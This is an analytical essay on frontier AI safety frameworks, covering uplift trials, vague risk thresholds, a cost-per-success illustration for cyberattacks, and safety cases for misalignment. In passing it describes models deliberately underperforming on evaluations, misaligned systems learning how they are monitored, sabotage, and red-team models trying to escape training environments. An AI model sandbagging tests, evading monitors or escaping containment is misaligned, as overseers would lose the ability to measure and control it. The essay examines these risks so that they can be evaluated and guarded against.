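Under the template, developers should start with the easiest risk models, on the reasoning that an AI that can't enable basic attacks is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere. That makes testing manageable, but how hard a task is for people is only a rough guide to how hard it is for an AI. The easiest route can also differ between a human attacker with AI help and an AI acting alone, because an AI agent inside a company may already have the passwords that an outside attacker would need.

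The timing premise differs just as much. Developers cannot list attacks that nobody has thought of, so the template relies on monitoring after release, a commitment to revise the safety case, and the ability to respond. This can work against customers whose accounts the developer can close, but it works less well for models that people have downloaded, as Goemans and colleagues recognise for open systems. Against a misaligned model inside the company, monitoring has to detect an adversary that may have learned how it is monitored, and a response may come too late if the damage is irreversible.

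Both inability arguments assume that testing elicited the model's full capabilities, so a model that deliberately underperformed could make both look sound. Two such arguments based on tests of the same model are therefore not independent evidence, even if only one used human participants.

Developers are also losing the option of arguing that their leading models lack the capability to cause harm. Once Anthropic treats a model as having CB-1 capabilities, it can't make this argument for known weapons and has to argue that its safeguards prevent misuse. For misalignment, its policy allows a simple case based mainly on limited capability when the risk is first plausible. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, Anthropic expects developers to add evidence about monitoring, restrictions on the AI and the AI's tendency to deceive people.

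### Putting a number on "material"

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 assessment of twelve frameworks, criticises thresholds that depend on subjective terms such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. The undefined "material uplift" threshold mentioned earlier has the same problem. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The median overall score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. The assessment scores written commitments, not practice, so a developer with a vague framework may still be careful, but outsiders cannot tell in advance which test result would make it act.

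The results of the Massachusetts laboratory trial make a fivefold increase very unlikely but are consistent with a doubling. If a developer hasn't set a number for "material" before seeing such results, it can choose one afterward that makes the AI's help count as material or one that doesn't.

Goemans and colleagues defend qualitative thresholds for risk, arguing that a precise limit would suggest more rigour than current methods can provide. Their objection is strongest against numbers such as an acceptable yearly probability of catastrophe, which nobody can yet estimate reliably. It is weaker against a limit on the effect in a trial, because researchers can measure success rates directly. Their template is also more specific than "material", because its criterion is whether the AI raises an attacker to the next tier of skill. The tiers would still need definitions, and help that stops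 just short of the next tier could matter if many people received it.

Anthropic's newer thresholds are more precise about automation than about help. Its threshold for automated research requires either replacing the entire research staff at no more than about five times the cost, or doubling the rate of progress largely because of automation. Doubling means making as much progress in one year as the baseline would produce in two. The threshold for "significantly" helping people with basic technical backgrounds has no similar figure. The research threshold has still been hard to apply, even with numbers. Anthropic clarified what it meant by doubling in April 2026 and revised the threshold again in July. It now says the threshold would not be met if AI greatly accelerated research but other factors slowed it, leaving overall progress no faster.

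In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed measuring how much an AI changes the time, skill and money a cyberattack requires. They would divide an attack into stages and look for those where AI could save attackers the most. This puts advice and automation on one scale, because both can reduce what an attacker needs for the same stage.

Suppose an attack takes 200 hours of skilled work at $100 an hour and succeeds 20% of the time. The cost per success is the cost of an attempt divided by the chance of success.

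| Method | Cost per attempt | Chance of success | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | $20,000 | 20% | $100,000 |
| Person with advice that saves 50 hours | $15,000 | 20% | $75,000 |
| Agent with five hours of supervision | $700 | 5% | $14,000 |

In this illustration, the agent cuts the cost per success by a factor of seven. An attacker with $100,000 could expect one success without AI and about seven with the agent. A trial that counted only successes would find no uplift from advice, and an autonomy test would show that the agent is worse than a person. Cost per success therefore reflects an increase in the volume of attacks that a comparison of success rates misses.

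The cost scale assumes that attackers can keep trying. If the first failure alerts the target, 20 cheap attempts may be worth less than one careful one. A state that already has the staff may also care little about saving money. Costs are hard to compare when nobody could previously complete a stage at any price. The scale is also a poor fit for unprompted harm, because an AI that uses its developer's computers does not pay for them and is limited by access and the chance of detection.

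### Matching the measure to the decision

The case for judging a release by uplift is that it can be responsible only for harm that would not have happened otherwise. If free tools already let people do the same thing, withholding one more model prevents little. Anthropic takes this approach to known weapons, recommending a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm.

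The same reasoning can go wrong if every developer applies it to its competitors' models. If five companies release equally dangerous models, each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own would change little, although withdrawing all five would remove the risk. The assessment of frameworks warns that comparisons with competitors could weaken standards collectively. Anthropic allows such comparisons but requires explicit approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust when a comparison plays a major role in a decision. It also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms. These rules make the reasoning visible, but the incentive to use it remains.

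Developers often have only weeks to decide, and a good trial with human participants takes months. Testing the AI alone is then a sensible substitute, and a cautious one if the developer treats an inconclusive result as a warning. OpenAI did this in August 2026, when it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical cyber level. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI paused Astra activities that did not meet stricter security requirements before it reached a final classification.

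When people must do some of the work, testing the AI alone is a cautious substitute for an uplift trial only if evaluators score the separate steps and count any serious strength as possible uplift. This will produce false alarms, and part of the burden falls on legitimate users. Anthropic temporarily set a wider safety margin for Opus 5.5's cyber safeguards while it works to make them flag fewer harmless requests. A later trial can help show whether such precautions are stricter than necessary.

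Misalignment needs a separate bound because the AI system itself is the adversary. What people could do using other tools is irrelevant if no person wants the harm, so Anthropic's recommendation for misalignment doesn't use that baseline. Anthropic recommends making a strong argument that AI systems "will not carry out sabotage" that makes a later catastrophe substantially more likely. Low uplift can be some evidence that the system lacks a particular skill, but only if the trial gave participants the tools and freedom to use that skill.

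Developers with highly capable models must rely more on propensity and containment. The December 2025 assessment found measures against loss of control "vastly underdeveloped" across the industry. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026 after the Hugging Face incident, describes more specific measures. OpenAI says it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it considers training without live internet access the responsible approach. It also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the training environment or contact agents they should not be able to reach.

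These attempts test the barriers more realistically than a general capability score can, because the attacking models have skills similar to those of the system being contained. But the results also depend on elicitation. If the models find no way out, the barriers may be strong, or the models may not have tried as hard as a misaligned system would.
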